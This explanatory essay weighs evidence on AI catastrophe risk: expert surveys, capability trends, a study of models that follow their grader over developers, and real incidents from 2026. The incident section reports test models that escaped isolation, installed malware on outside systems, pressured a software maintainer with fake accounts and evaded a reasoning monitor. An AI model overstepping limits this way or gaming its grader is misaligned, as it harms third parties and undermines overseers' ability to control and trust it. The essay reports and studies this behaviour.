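AI Impacts randomly gave each respondent one of three versions of its extinction question. The median answer was 5 per cent among those asked how likely future AI advances were to cause human extinction or severe disempowerment, and 10 per cent among those asked how likely this was to happen because people could not control AI. The second outcome is a special case of the first, so it cannot be more probable. Mentioning a cause probably made the outcome easier to imagine.

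The scale on which people answer has an even stronger effect. In one experiment by the Forecasting Research Institute, researchers gave respondents the odds of some rare events (for death by lightning, 1 in 300,000) and then had them answer in the form "1 in X". These respondents gave probabilities of extinction nearly a million times lower than those of people who had answered in percentages. AI Impacts doubts that this explains its own result, because someone who meant one in a million would have typed 0 or 1 per cent, not 5. That is a good reply for the median, but the experiment also suggests that many people have no settled probability in mind until asked for one.

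Thomas Dietterich, a former president of the Association for the Advancement of Artificial Intelligence, declined to take part in the AI Impacts survey. He objected that respondents had to assume, for some questions, that machines would eventually outperform people at everything. A question about AI's overall effect on humanity did include this assumption, and the median respondent gave extremely bad outcomes a 5 per cent chance. The medians were at least as high for the extinction questions, which did not include it.

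It is also unclear how many respondents were thinking of extinction. AI Impacts acknowledges that some may have had other disasters in mind, and that calling the result a "risk of extinction" can mislead. One person at the 2026 summit put the chance of extinction below 10 per cent but saw a significant chance of permanent disempowerment. The Forecasting Research Institute's current expert panel uses a clearer measure, which asks about a catastrophe directly caused by AI that kills more than a tenth of the world's population (*Forecasting Major Risks from AI*).

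O'Donovan and colleagues at UCL avoided asking AI researchers for probabilities, which the team thinks hide how uncertain and varied researchers' opinions are. Instead, it asked, "What one thing most worries you about AI?" The most common answers were malicious use, misuse and misinformation. The team concludes that only 3 per cent of AI researchers prioritise existential risk.

That figure does not contradict the AI Impacts survey. Someone who gives extinction a 5 per cent chance might worry more about misinformation, which is already happening. The result also depends on how the team sorted the answers. It counted "alignment and control" separately from existential risk, although one of its examples of existential risk was "Rogue AI taking over". Together the two categories could account for as much as 7.4 per cent, which would put them fourth, just ahead of the effect on jobs. This survey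 is good evidence that catastrophe is not most researchers' main worry, but it provides very little evidence of how probable they think it is.

### Who did not answer

Only 15 per cent of the people AI Impacts contacted took part in its survey. On one version of the extinction question, 47 per cent of respondents put the chance at 10 per cent or more. Among everyone contacted, the share could be anywhere from about 7 per cent, if no non-respondent would have put it that high, to about 92 per cent, if all of them would have. Narrowing this range requires evidence about whether people's opinions affected their decision to answer.

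AI Impacts has fairly good evidence that its survey's median estimate, a 5 per cent chance of extremely bad outcomes, did not depend much on who chose to respond. The invitation mentioned "the future of AI progress" but not risk, and about 95 per cent of those who answered any question finished the survey. The median was also 5 per cent among people who had given little or no thought to smarter-than-human machines, so committed activists did not produce that figure. Margaret Mitchell, an AI ethics researcher who ignored the invitation, suspected that junior researchers were more likely to respond. But Grace and colleagues found that seniority made little difference to respondents' estimates.

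The UCL survey has a lower response rate. The team reports 7.6 per cent, which is the share of the 99,516 people invited who started the survey. AI Impacts says 4 per cent, which is close to the 4.3 per cent who gave the answers that the team analysed.

Selection affects the summit poll far more. People who attend a summit on existential risk have mostly decided that the risk is large, and the 59 were those who also agreed to share their answers publicly. Their median of 25 per cent describes that community, not AI researchers in general. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* (2026) reports an even higher figure, an average of about 50 per cent, on a similar question put to people at a public event on AI risk at Harvard.

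### Does ignorance make people less worried?

Field found that respondents tended either to regard AI as a tool that people can control and switch off, or to expect advanced AI to act as an agent and try to preserve itself. The first group knew less about AI safety research. Of all respondents, 63 per cent had never heard of instrumental convergence or knew only the name, and those who knew least about it were the most likely to say that people overstate catastrophic risks. Among respondents who knew the term "scalable oversight" (ways to supervise AI that is more capable than its supervisors), 15 per cent agreed that people can always turn off a misbehaving AI, compared with 41 per cent of the rest.

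Field suggests that sceptics may be unfamiliar with the research rather than opposed to its premises, in which case reading it would make more of them worry. Another explanation is that people who already find the premises plausible go on to learn the vocabulary, while those who find them far-fetched see no reason to. Similarly, few people who reject astrology can explain its technical terms, and learning them would not change their minds.

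Both explanations predict the same correlation. Field's survey included a small experiment that could help tell them apart. Respondents read a short passage, in most cases a warning about AI or other technology, and their opinions hardly changed. This counts slightly against the first explanation, but a few minutes of reading is a weak substitute for knowing a field. The correlation is modest, with familiarity with instrumental convergence accounting for only about 5 per cent of the variation in whether people thought catastrophic risks were overstated. About a tenth of the sample were safety researchers, mostly from the fellowship programme that funded the study, who were both well informed and very worried.

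Longer debate has not produced agreement either. The Forecasting Research Institute brought together 22 people, half of them worried about AI and half sceptical, to spend weeks examining why they disagreed. *Results from an adversarial collaboration on AI risk* reports that the worried group, all experts in the subject, gave a 20 per cent chance of existential catastrophe from AI by 2100. The sceptics, who were mainly superforecasters, gave 0.12 per cent. Neither group moved much towards the other, although everyone now knew the arguments, so ignorance of them cannot fully explain the disagreement.

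The two groups' forecasts for the next thousand years were much closer. The sceptics gave a 30 per cent chance that AI would cause extinction or other severe and lasting harm to humanity, and the worried group gave 40 per cent. Much of their disagreement was apparently about how soon AI could become that powerful and whether people would have time to adapt. Superforecasters earned their reputation on questions that could be settled within a few years, usually about familiar kinds of event. That record is a reason to take them seriously, but it does not show that they are good at predicting a new technology's effects over 75 years. The experts have no such record, and they chose their field partly because they thought the danger was real.

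### September 2026

On 8 September 2026 Jacob Coxon, a researcher who had spent about three years at OpenAI and then Anthropic, resigned from Anthropic in a post on X. Coxon accused both companies of "gambling with our lives" and wrote that the people building AI earnestly believed it could kill everyone by the end of the decade. Evan Hubinger, who leads alignment science at Anthropic, replied that "we really do earnestly believe AI could kill all humans". Hubinger put the chance of this happening within ten years above 10 per cent, and added that the company did not yet have a plan for aligning a superintelligence.

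Coxon's post had passed 150 million views by 10 September, according to *The AI extinction warning that split Silicon Valley* (Constantin, 2026). Similar warnings had drawn far less attention. When Jan Leike left OpenAI in 2024 over safety, the announcement drew 6.1 million views, and Mrinank Sharma's resignation from Anthropic in February 2026 drew about a million. *Why did this AI doomer moment break the internet* (Lichtenberg, 2026) explains the difference by the audience rather than the argument. Most Americans had turned against new data centres in early 2026, largely because of electricity prices, so many people were already angry with the industry. The summer's hacking incidents had also made a loss of control easier to imagine.

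Politicians reacted within days. Senator Ted Cruz, a Republican, called the risk "scary as hell", and Senator Bernie Sanders, an independent on the left, proposed a ban on superintelligence. A senior Pentagon official dismissed the warning. Lichtenberg also considers an "availability cascade", in which a claim seems more plausible the more often people hear it. A cascade can spread a true claim as easily as a false one, so 150 million views are not evidence that a claim is true or false.

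Some people suspected the resignation was a marketing stunt, since Anthropic was about to sell shares to the public. Coxon told Axios' *Scoop* (2026) that the resignation came two months before any of the Anthropic shares would have vested, though Coxon still owned a stake in OpenAI. Giving up the shares is good evidence that Coxon was sincere, but much weaker evidence that AI will kill anyone, because sincere people are often wrong.

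Hubinger and several colleagues confirmed that such fears are common at Anthropic. One of them, Samuel Marks, wrote that senior employees are generally the most concerned. They may know more because they have seen systems that the public has not. But Anthropic's founders, who are now among its most senior people, left OpenAI partly because they were worried about safety, so senior employees would be more concerned even if they had learned nothing from their positions.

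Much of the public heard a more immediate warning than Hubinger intended. City AM's *Anthropic researcher quits as colleague warns AI could ‘kill all humans’* reports that Hubinger thought the risk from current models was low and was worried about a future superintelligence created by AI systems repeatedly improving themselves. Axios explains that inside a laboratory, "10 per cent" can be shorthand for great uncertainty about something new, whereas passengers who heard it from an aircraft maker's head of safety would refuse to board. The passengers' reaction is reasonable, because being unsure of a risk does not make it smaller. Someone who thinks the true risk is equally likely to be 1 per cent or 19 per cent should still put the chance of disaster at 10 per cent.

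## What evidence and institutions now bear on AI catastrophe

No AI catastrophe has happened, so nobody can check Hubinger's 10 per cent estimate, or any other expert's, against past cases. Researchers can still test parts of the argument behind these estimates. They measure what AI systems can do, run experiments on what goals systems have learned, and investigate cases where systems attacked real targets. But many of the findings, alarming or comforting, would be likely whether or not catastrophe is a serious prospect.

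### How long a task AI can complete

METR, a non-profit research group in California, publishes the best-known measure of AI capability. It hires professionals in software, machine learning and cybersecurity, who have about five years' experience on average, and times them on a large set of tasks. It then gives AI agents the same tasks and fits a curve that relates each agent's success rate to the time people needed. The agent's "time horizon" is the length of task at which the curve predicts success half the time. In terms of odds, the curve is:

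odds of success = (h / t)ᵇ

Here h is the agent's time horizon, t is the time a person needs for the task, and b is how sharply the odds of success fall as tasks get longer. If b is 1 and h is 8 hours, the odds of success are 4 to 1 (an 80 per cent chance) on a 2-hour task and 1 to 4 (a 20 per cent chance) on a 32-hour task.

An 8-hour horizon refers to how long the tasks take people, as METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains. People often misread it as how long an agent works alone, but agents usually finish several times faster than people. It also doesn't mean that an agent can do an experienced employee's daily work. The tasks are self-contained, with clear instructions and answers that a computer can score, so METR compares its human testers to new hires who know nothing about the project.

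In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reported in November 2026 that public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new, harder set of tasks. Horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months, or growing roughly tenfold each year.

Models did worse when METR also tested them on tasks that require judgement. According to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026), models designed new tests of AI, but METR's staff considered none of them useful. Models were also worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. But METR rated the newer models "borderline above the bar" at designing tests, up from "clearly below the bar" a year earlier.

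### How far to trust the trend

The doubling time is more reliable than the horizons. METR (2026) acknowledged that in its previous task set, it had timed people on only 5 of the 31 tasks of eight hours or more and had estimated the times for the rest. The blogger ErnestScribbler (2026) reanalysed the newer data to allow for such uncertainty in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, and found that the doubling time never changed by more than 10 per cent, but that a systematic error in the human times could make every horizon 2.3 times too long or too short.

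The statistician William Fithian (2026) found a different problem in *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons*. On 228 tasks, difficulty for AI hardly rose as the time people need increased from 2 minutes to 30. He concludes that going from a horizon of 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases. This makes some of the early growth less impressive, but it does not undermine the growth since March 2025, when the horizon was already longer than 30 minutes.

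The trend has also roughly matched a forecast. In January 2026 the forecaster Ajeya Cotra guessed that the longest horizon would be 24 hours by the end of the year, and probably between 15 and 40. By March, when a model had reached about 12 hours, she thought her guess was much too low (Cotra, 2026, *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*). The November figure was 27 hours, close to her January guess, although METR had changed the tasks in the meantime.

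Benchmarks may overstate how well AI does real work. In *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, the technology writer Ramez Naam (2026) compared benchmark results with data that OpenAI and Google had published on tasks their own staff gave to AI. He estimated that, for the same models at an 80 per cent success rate, the time horizon implied by benchmarks was 33 times OpenAI's internal figure and 41 times Google's. The comparison is indirect because Naam converted scores on another index into time horizons. Some of the staff's tasks may also have been impossible for anyone. Still, his result agrees with a trial at the research group Epoch AI. Hong (2026) reports in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* that none of six leading models met the standard expected of an employee.

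Rapidly growing horizons are strong evidence against the view that AI progress would stall. They help much less in deciding between Hubinger's view and that of Narayanan and Kapoor, who argue from limits to skill and slow adoption, which high test scores don't contradict. Kapoor told reporters that the models' weakness on open-ended tasks was no surprise. A better test is whether the gap between performance on benchmarks and on real work closes. It should shrink within a few years if AI will soon surpass people at research and planning, but much of it should remain if AI is a normal technology. The evidence so far is mixed. Naam thinks the gap is widening, but METR's staff saw clear improvement at one kind of judgement within a year.

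### Models that side with their grader

A highly capable system is dangerous only if it has the wrong aims. Developers now train models largely by reinforcement learning, in which a grader, usually a computer program, scores each answer and the training makes high-scoring answers more likely. A model might learn to do what its developers want or to get high scores, and it would behave the same either way as long as the grader rewards what the developers want.

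In July 2026 Højmark, Scheurer and colleagues (2026), in *Measuring Reward-Seeking by Instilling Contrastive Beliefs*, described a way to separate them. The team came from OpenAI and Apollo Research, a group that studies deceptive AI. It made two copies of a model and trained them further on invented news articles, textbooks and papers. The first copy's documents described a grader that rewards one style of computer code and developers who prefer the opposite style. The second copy's documents reversed these preferences. The researchers then asked both copies to write code and calculated:

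grader gap = (first copy's use of the first style) − (second copy's use of the first style)

If the first copy uses the style 70 per cent of the time and the second 30 per cent, the gap is 40 points, so the model tends to follow the grader's preference. A model unaffected by either preference would have a gap of zero, and one that followed its developers' preference would have a negative gap.

The team applied this method to versions of OpenAI's o3 model from different stages of one training run, which included no safety training. Later versions sided with the grader more than earlier ones did. When the documents described a conflict between users and developers and didn't mention the grader, the gap stayed small.

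The researchers found the same pattern in tests of honesty. In one test, the model had to promise a supervisor not to use a certain tool, but then could not finish its task without using it. In another, it faced bad consequences unless it falsified reports. The late version's honesty depended heavily on whether it had learned that the grader rewards honesty or finishing the task, while the early version's depended on this only slightly.

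The team checked the method on a model that other researchers had deliberately trained to cheat on its tests. Its grader gap was 86 points, compared with 33 for the ordinary version. A second model, which had learned to cheat less thoroughly, showed a much smaller change.

This is direct evidence for the second premise of the argument for catastrophe, that training can produce aims the developers did not intend, but it is weaker evidence for catastrophe itself. The researchers' definition does not distinguish a model that wants approval for its own sake from one that seeks approval to avoid modification or gain influence later. Redwood Research's *Fitness-Seekers* separates wanting a high score on the current task from similar motives that carry other risks. A model that cares only about its current score has little reason to plan a takeover.

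Suppose a finding like this was 90 per cent likely if AI catastrophe is a serious prospect, and 60 per cent likely if it is not, since exploiting scoring rules is a familiar engineering fault in machines. The likelihood ratio is then 1.5, which would raise a 5 per cent probability to only about 7 per cent.

Safety training might remove the fault before release. Højmark and colleagues doubt that this would be easy, because a model that aims for high scores from its grader would also behave well while the grader is scoring its safety.

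### Training that carried over to new situations

Other experiments are more encouraging. Kutasov and colleagues (*Teaching Claude Why*, May 2026) worked with older versions of Claude, Anthropic's family of models. When they trained a model to advise people facing ethical dilemmas, its own misbehaviour fell to about zero in a test that put it in fictional dilemmas, even though giving advice is quite different from acting. Training on stories about well-behaved AI also helped, as did training on documents explaining how Anthropic wants Claude to act and why.

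The researchers also trained a model directly on cases like those in the test. Its test score improved, but it did no better on separate audits, so a company that looked only at the test would have been misled. Teaching the reasons for good behaviour seemed to change the model more broadly.

This result would be surprising if developers could not influence a model's aims beyond the cases they trained it on, so it is evidence against the view that alignment is nearly certain to fail. It is weaker evidence against a 10 or 20 per cent chance of failure, because people who hold that estimate already expect some methods to work. The success is also not general. In December 2026 Jack Lindsey of Anthropic's interpretability team, which studies what happens inside models, wrote that alignment training "often generalizes poorly".

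### When test models attacked real systems

In July 2026 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had broken out of an isolated test environment. One had entered the systems of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. Anthropic then searched its own records. *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* (2026) reports three cases in which Claude models broke into the systems of outside organisations.

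By September, Anthropic had found a fourth case. All four occurred in hacking exercises that an outside partner had built. The model was told that it was in a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had left it connected. In the most serious case, Claude Mythos 5 uploaded malicious software to a public library of code. Fifteen outside systems installed it, and the model used what it gained from one of them to enter a security company's database.

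Anthropic at first described these cases as closer to operational failures, because the models had written that they believed their targets were simulated. It withdrew that explanation in September, after its researchers reran Mythos 5 from various points in the incident and varied the evidence that the internet was real. Stronger evidence made the model more likely to acknowledge possible harm but did not meaningfully change what it did. It stopped only when the evidence was unmistakable. Anthropic concluded that the model had interpreted evidence in whatever way let it continue, and had been reckless in pursuing its task.

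Claude Opus 4.7 recognised that its target was a real company but assumed that it was part of the exercise. It attacked much less often when researchers added clues that the attack was unauthorised. An internal research model stopped as soon as it realised that its target was real, but it carried on in most reruns.

Government testers had a similar incident at about the same time. The UK AI Security Institute (AISI) tests models under conditions its *Incident Report* calls deliberately permissive, with internet access allowed and some safety filters turned off. AI Incident Database's *Incident 1633* lists 19 unsanctioned actions on the live internet, 17 of them by Mythos 5. The model submitted malicious code to a real software project and created fake accounts to pressure its maintainer. The maintainer refused the code, and AISI found no resulting harm, according to iTnews' *Anthropic's Mythos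 5 targeted real developers in UK cyber test*.

In October the institute published a replay of the scenario, *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident*. Telling Mythos 5 that its target was a real person with no connection to the test did not make it attack less often. When the researchers asked the model about such an attack separately, it often answered that the attack would be harmful.

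### Accidents or warnings?

Some security specialists blame the people who ran the tests. McKerchar's *When AI doesn't know the target is real* treats the cases at OpenAI and Anthropic as containment failures, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic said Claude hacked three companies* points out that the models would not have attacked anyone without prompting. Both are right that a properly isolated test would have prevented the harm. But the British replay makes it hard to argue that Mythos 5 attacked only because it thought nobody real was involved.

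The measured rate of such behaviour depends on which runs are counted. Anthropic searched about 481 million records of its models at work and found only the four incidents, across seven runs. That is about one run in 69 million, but almost none of the others gave the model a comparable opportunity. In a simulated version of the exercise, Mythos 5 took a severely harmful action about 80 per cent of the time. Two newer models, Claude Opus 5 and Mythos 5.1, did so about 30 per cent of the time.

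That fall is encouraging but hard to interpret, because the newer models may have better aims or may just be better at recognising tests. In Anthropic's version, they took harmful actions only after correctly stating that their surroundings were simulated. The British institute also found that newer Claude models attacked less and more often said they were being tested.

If AI catastrophe is a serious prospect, we would expect early systems to sometimes override limits to finish a task, and more dangerous systems to also hide what they do, gather resources for later use and resist correction. If it is not, we would expect accidents to stay within the assigned task and become rarer as engineers fix their causes. The incidents fit the prediction about early systems but not the one about more dangerous systems. Anthropic found no concealment, no coordination between models and no goals beyond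 the exercise. Mythos 5 did try to obtain money, but only to pay for something its task required. This is a small example of instrumental convergence, the third premise of the argument.

The incidents also reveal weaknesses in oversight. One took place in January 2026, but Anthropic did not find it until August. Its audits before release had given no warning of misbehaviour this severe. When Anthropic tested its monitors on the records, the new live monitors reliably caught such behaviour. However, a monitor that reads a model's written reasoning afterwards missed the Mythos 5 case, because it classified the targets as simulated based on that reasoning.

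### Who gathers and judges the evidence

Much of this evidence comes from the companies that make the models. Several other bodies collect or review it, with very different access.

| Body | Who pays | What it can see | Whether outsiders can check its work |
|---|---|---|---|
| Company safety reports | The company | Everything | Only what the company publishes |
| METR | Donors | Public models, and whatever companies agree to share | Time-horizon data and code are public, but some tasks and company data are not |
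| UK AI Security Institute | The British government | Public models, and some unreleased ones by agreement | Published results only, unless the model is available |
| International AI Safety Report | Mainly the British government | Published research | Yes, where the original studies allow it |
| UN scientific panel | The United Nations | Published research | Yes, where the original studies allow it |

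METR's study of Anthropic in autumn 2026 shows what can be learned when a company grants access to its private data. METR used the data to estimate how much AI was speeding up AI research, which matters because many people who fear catastrophe expect it to come from systems that improve themselves. It estimated that Anthropic was making progress about twice as fast as its historical rate (plausible range 1.3 to 3 times), and guessed that AI was responsible for around 80 per cent of the acceleration. Because of this, *Q3.5 Timelines Update* (Lifland, Halstead and colleagues, 2026) moved its forecast for AI that could replace a company's entire human research staff to 2027.

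Other researchers can't examine most of the basis for that estimate. METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) discloses that Anthropic redacted a majority of the evidence METR had found most informative. Anthropic said that rival developers could use the confidential details to speed up their own work. That is a safety concern as well as a commercial one. Naam calls the secrecy irresponsible in a company that expects AI to double its pace of progress soon. METR had at least secured the right to reveal that evidence was redacted and whether its findings depended on that evidence.

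The arrangement also left METR free to disagree. In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic judged the catastrophic risk from its models to be low. METR agreed in its *Review of the "Risks from automated R&D" section in Anthropic's Risk Report* (2026), but thought the models might already have crossed the company's early warning threshold. A separate agreement gives METR at least eight weeks to investigate the hacking incidents, with wide access to records and employees, who may share confidential information.

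Outsiders can repeat some of the work without anyone's permission. Fithian and ErnestScribbler, for example, reanalyzed data that METR had made public. Anyone with enough computing power could try the grader experiment on the two models that the team used to check its method, because those models' weights are public. But only OpenAI has the versions of o3 that produced the main result. Anthropic has published the record of the Mythos 5 incident, so others can reinterpret it, but they need an invitation to use the model. Outsiders can study an unreleased model only if its developer agrees, whereas astronomers in any country can track an asteroid.

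Government institutes have more authority than a non-profit but still depend on the companies' cooperation. AISI examined a pre-release version of Claude Opus 4.5, and its *Investigating models for misalignment* describes such tests as "still nascent". The July incident happened during the institute's own testing, so its staff were investigating a failure they were partly responsible for. They disclosed it within about ten days.

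The International AI Safety Report and the UN panel can tell governments where specialists agree, but they do no experiments and so add no independent measurements. Governments commissioned the report after a summit in Britain in 2023. Yoshua Bengio chairs it, and more than 100 experts contribute, including nominees from about 30 countries. The UN General Assembly created the panel in August 2025. Its 40 members serve as individuals and summarise existing research each year. *The METR Chart and Exponential AI Progress*, an explainer, describes METR's time-horizon chart as a key reference for the International AI Safety Report, so finding the same trend in the chart and the report is not independent confirmation.

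### The OpenAI pause

OpenAI stopped training and evaluating its most capable models on 20 September 2026, after a research model gained limited access to the internet, and resumed on 1 October. The company had already announced a two-week pause in some of its reinforcement learning in August, Axios reported.

OpenAI reported in *Managing frontier AI risk* (November 2026) that its most advanced training now runs without live internet access and that its strongest models continually test the barriers that contain them. It said that a central system can now stop a model's output within 35 seconds of an order to halt, and that staff must now review a model before it moves from research to internal use and again before public release.

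The pause is some evidence against the fourth premise, that people will be unable to correct a failure. OpenAI noticed the problem, stopped work and made changes, much as Narayanan and Kapoor would expect. But the premise is about a superintelligence, and the September model was not one. A 35-second halt works only on a system running on the company's computers, not on a copy elsewhere.

Stopping for eleven days in the middle of a commercial race was expensive, so OpenAI's managers evidently took the problem seriously. The pause is better evidence of their beliefs than of the size of the danger. OpenAI decided for itself when to stop and when it was safe to resume, and the public has only the company's account of what the model did.

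## How far the historical cases apply to AI

The table compares what changed expert opinion in the main cases. The years run from the first full statement of each claim to roughly when most specialists accepted it.

| Case | Physical traces | Independent replication | Mechanism | Confirmed prediction | Direct observation | Institution that helped | Years to acceptance |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
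| Species extinction, from 1796 | Bones | Yes | Disputed | Explorers found no mammoths | Not of fossil species | Paris museum | About 20 |
| Falling stones, from 1794 | Stones containing nickel | Yes | A wrong one | No | Yes | Royal Society, French government | 9 |
| Meteor Crater, from 1891 | Coesite | Yes | Only after bomb tests | No, buried iron never found | No | US Geological Survey | About 70 |
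| Scabland flood, from 1923 | Channels, giant ripples | Yes | Lake Missoula | Flood signs downstream | No | None decisive | About 40 |
| K–Pg impact, from 1980 | Iridium, quartz, crater | Yes, partly blind | Yes | Iridium on land, a crater | No | Snowbird conferences | 11, longer for its role in the extinction |
| Present asteroid hazard, from 1981 | Craters | Yes | Yes | Comet hit Jupiter on time | On Jupiter | NASA | 17 |
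| Younger Dryas impact, from 2007 | Disputed | Often failed | Possible | No crater | No | None decisive | Not accepted |
| Nuclear winter, from 1983 | No | Models disagree | Yes, in outline | No | No | National Academies | Severity disputed after 43 |
| **AI catastrophe** | No | Parts of the argument | Disputed | Early signs at most | No | New, and dependent on companies | Unresolved |

Whenever specialists accepted that a past catastrophe had happened, they had physical traces to examine, and other researchers could repeat the main findings. Knowing the correct mechanism mattered less. Naturalists accepted extinction while they still disagreed about its cause, and the mistaken theory that meteorites came from volcanoes on the Moon made it easier to believe that stones fell from the sky.

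No AI catastrophe has happened, so scientists have no traces of one to examine. The absence of traces is only weak evidence against the danger, since they would be missing whether or not a future catastrophe was likely. The closest case is nuclear winter, another catastrophe that people could cause but haven't. Scientists have studied it for 43 years without agreeing on how severe it would be.

### Experts have dismissed real dangers

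People who fear AI catastrophe often mention experts who were confidently wrong. The philosopher Huw Price, who co-founded the Centre for the Study of Existential Risk at Cambridge, gives a famous example in *Risk and Scientific Reputation* (2022). The physicist Ernest Rutherford called atomic power "moonshine" the day before Leo Szilard worked out how a chain reaction could release it.

One such error shows only that experts are sometimes wrong, which hardly anyone denies. Physicists also said that perpetual motion was impossible, and they were right. The same objection applies to people who dismiss AI risk by citing a single fear that came to nothing, such as the Victorian worry that rail travel would drive passengers mad. That example shows only that some warnings are false, which everyone already knew.

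A list of expert errors would be better evidence if someone had chosen the cases without selection bias, which makes examples unrepresentative. Suppose experts dismissed 1,000 claims of catastrophe, of which 10 were true. Historians might write about 8 of the true claims, because a vindicated outsider makes a good story, but only 12 of the 990 false ones. Their readers would see the outsider proved right in 8 of 20 cases, or 40 per cent, although only 1 per cent of the dismissed claims were true.

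Price concedes that history contains far more fringe proposals that failed than ones that succeeded, though nobody knows the real figures. In 2015 he complained that scientists refused to look at evidence for cold fusion (nuclear reactions at close to room temperature), and he hoped to win a dinner bet with a friend over a reactor built by an Italian engineer. Four years later, a team funded by Google reported that its experiments had found no evidence of cold fusion.

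A past error is more useful when people might be repeating it. Gilbert's search for buried iron at Meteor Crater could not have detected an impact that destroyed the meteorite. Safety tests have a similar weakness if an AI system can recognise them. Researchers can check for this weakness, but they would have nothing to check if they knew only that Gilbert was wrong.

Chladni and Bretz also faced more scepticism from other scientists than people who warn about AI do today. Many AI researchers already consider catastrophe a real possibility, and some of the loudest warnings come from people who build the systems.

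### Earlier predictions of doom

Sceptics have their own version of this argument, that people have always predicted doom and always been wrong. *The 100-Year Extinction Panic Is Back, Right on Schedule* (Harper, 2024) describes a wave of such predictions in the 1920s, after a world war and a pandemic. In 1924 Winston Churchill wrote that humanity had acquired the tools to exterminate itself. The novelist H. G. Wells and the biologist J. B. S. Haldane had similar fears. In Karel Čapek's play *R.U.R.*, robots wipe out humanity. When the play opened in Tokyo in 1923, it so alarmed the biologist Makoto Nishimura that he set out to build a benevolent robot.

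Harper, a scholar of environmental studies, thinks these panics flare up when science, technology and politics change quickly, and fade as people get used to the changes. The writer Ben Landau-Taylor describes the stages of a panic in Palladium's *The Lifecycle of an Apocalypse*. First, intellectuals identify something that could, in an extreme case, destroy civilisation. They or others then describe how it might happen within a decade or two, and popular writers drop the qualifications. After twenty or thirty years without a disaster, most people lose interest, although nobody has refuted the original argument.

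This is a plausible account of how fears spread, but it is harder to say how many of the predictions were wrong. Churchill also imagined a small bomb with the force of a thousand tons of explosive, and a far more powerful one destroyed Hiroshima 21 years later. He was right about the direction of weapons technology, even though humanity survived. Landau-Taylor counts nuclear winter as a failed prediction, but research groups still disagree about it.

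People may also have prevented some disasters by taking the warnings seriously. Landau-Taylor notes that industry cleaned up its pollution and replaced the chemicals that were damaging the ozone layer, mostly because governments required it. A simple count of predicted disasters that never happened would include these warnings along with the false alarms.

Neither writer thinks the record settles the question of AI. Harper wants governments to treat AI as an urgent priority, and objects mainly to the belief that disaster is inevitable. Landau-Taylor doubts that AI is close to destroying civilisation but says each prediction should be judged on its technical merits.

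### Which past cases to count

To estimate a probability from history, a forecaster has to choose a set of comparable past cases, called a reference class. Freitas-Groff's *AGI Catastrophe and Takeover* uses several reference classes to estimate the chance that superhuman AI causes human extinction. The figures below are weighted averages of the estimates within each class. Where an estimate depends on the length of time considered, the figure covers fifty years.

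| Reference class | What Freitas-Groff measured | Average |
|---|---|---|
| Newly dominant species | Share of other species they drove extinct | 6.7% |
| Threatening inventions | Chance of extinction from the next one, given none so far | 3.9% |
| Consumer products | Share with a serious defect | 2.3% |
| Current AI systems | Chance of an incident that kills everyone, projected from past incidents | 0.07% |
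| Known extinction threats | Estimated risk from asteroids, supernovae, biological weapons and similar dangers | 0.005% |

The highest average is more than 1,200 times the lowest. Freitas-Groff combined the classes in different ways and obtained starting probabilities for extinction by 2070 from 1 in 10,000 to 1 in 6. The share of human resources that AI might come to control was larger, at 5 to 60 per cent. That figure may be more relevant to a permanent loss of control, although a system could manage many resources on people's behalf.

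Critics call this "reference-class tennis", in which each side answers the other's reference class with one of its own. Freitas-Groff replies that some classes are more plausible than others, and that the exercise at least shows which comparison a high or low estimate depends on. Here the high estimates depend heavily on what humans did to other animals.

That reply is fair, but we can't choose between the reference classes without settling much of the original dispute about what advanced AI will be like. People drove other species extinct because they had aims of their own and were better at pursuing them. The arrival of humans is a good comparison if advanced AI will be like that, but earlier inventions are a better one if people will go on directing it as they direct other machines.

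The same problem affects the "doomsday argument", which estimates how many people will ever live from the number born so far, about 117 billion. If you are equally likely to be anywhere in the order of all human births, there is a 95 per cent chance that you are not among the first 5 per cent. In that case, the total will be less than 20 × 117 billion, or about 2.3 trillion. *On the foundations of anthropic reasoning* (2026) points out that the forecast becomes more optimistic if it counts all mammals or all animals instead of only humans, because many more of them have already been born. Some critics reject the assumption that a person is like a random draw from everyone who will ever live, and without it the argument fails.

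The forum post *We should expect to worry more about speculative risks* suggests that unclear priors help explain why estimates of AI risk vary so widely. Many people start from a low probability and wait for arguments to raise it, but there is no agreed method for choosing the starting probability.

### What a clean record can prove

A third argument is that no technology has ever wiped out humanity. The record is genuine, and statisticians have a simple way to work out how reassuring it is. If each trial has a probability p of disaster, the chance of getting through n trials without one is:

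(1 − p)ⁿ

Setting this equal to 5 per cent and solving for p gives approximately 3/n, a result known as the rule of three. If p were any higher, such a clean record would have less than a 5 per cent chance. *Probability of adverse events that have not yet occurred* (Eypasch, Lefering and colleagues, 1995) recommended the rule to surgeons who were reporting no deaths from new operations. A surgeon with 100 patients and no deaths can rule out only death rates above about 3 per cent.

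The space shuttle shows how little a short record of success proves. Price (2023) recounts in *Big Bang, Low Bar* that NASA's managers aimed for a 1 in 100,000 risk of catastrophic failure, while engineers put the risk at about 1 in 100 launches. The shuttle had completed 24 missions when *Challenger* exploded in January 1986. Those 24 successes were consistent with either figure, because they ruled out only failure rates above about 12 per cent. NASA eventually lost two shuttles in 135 missions, close to the engineers' estimate.

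For AI, the first difficulty is deciding what counts as a trial. If each year since the release of ChatGPT in late 2022 counts as a trial, there have been four, and the exact calculation rules out only risks above 53 per cent a year. If each released model counts as a trial and there have been 300, the same calculation rules out risks above 1 per cent per model. But even at a risk of 1 per cent per model, the next 300 models would have a 95 per cent chance of causing at least one catastrophe.

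A more serious difficulty is that the rule applies only to similar trials, and AI models are quickly becoming more capable. The safety of weaker models is poor evidence that stronger ones will be safe, particularly if the danger begins only when a system can outwit the people supervising it.

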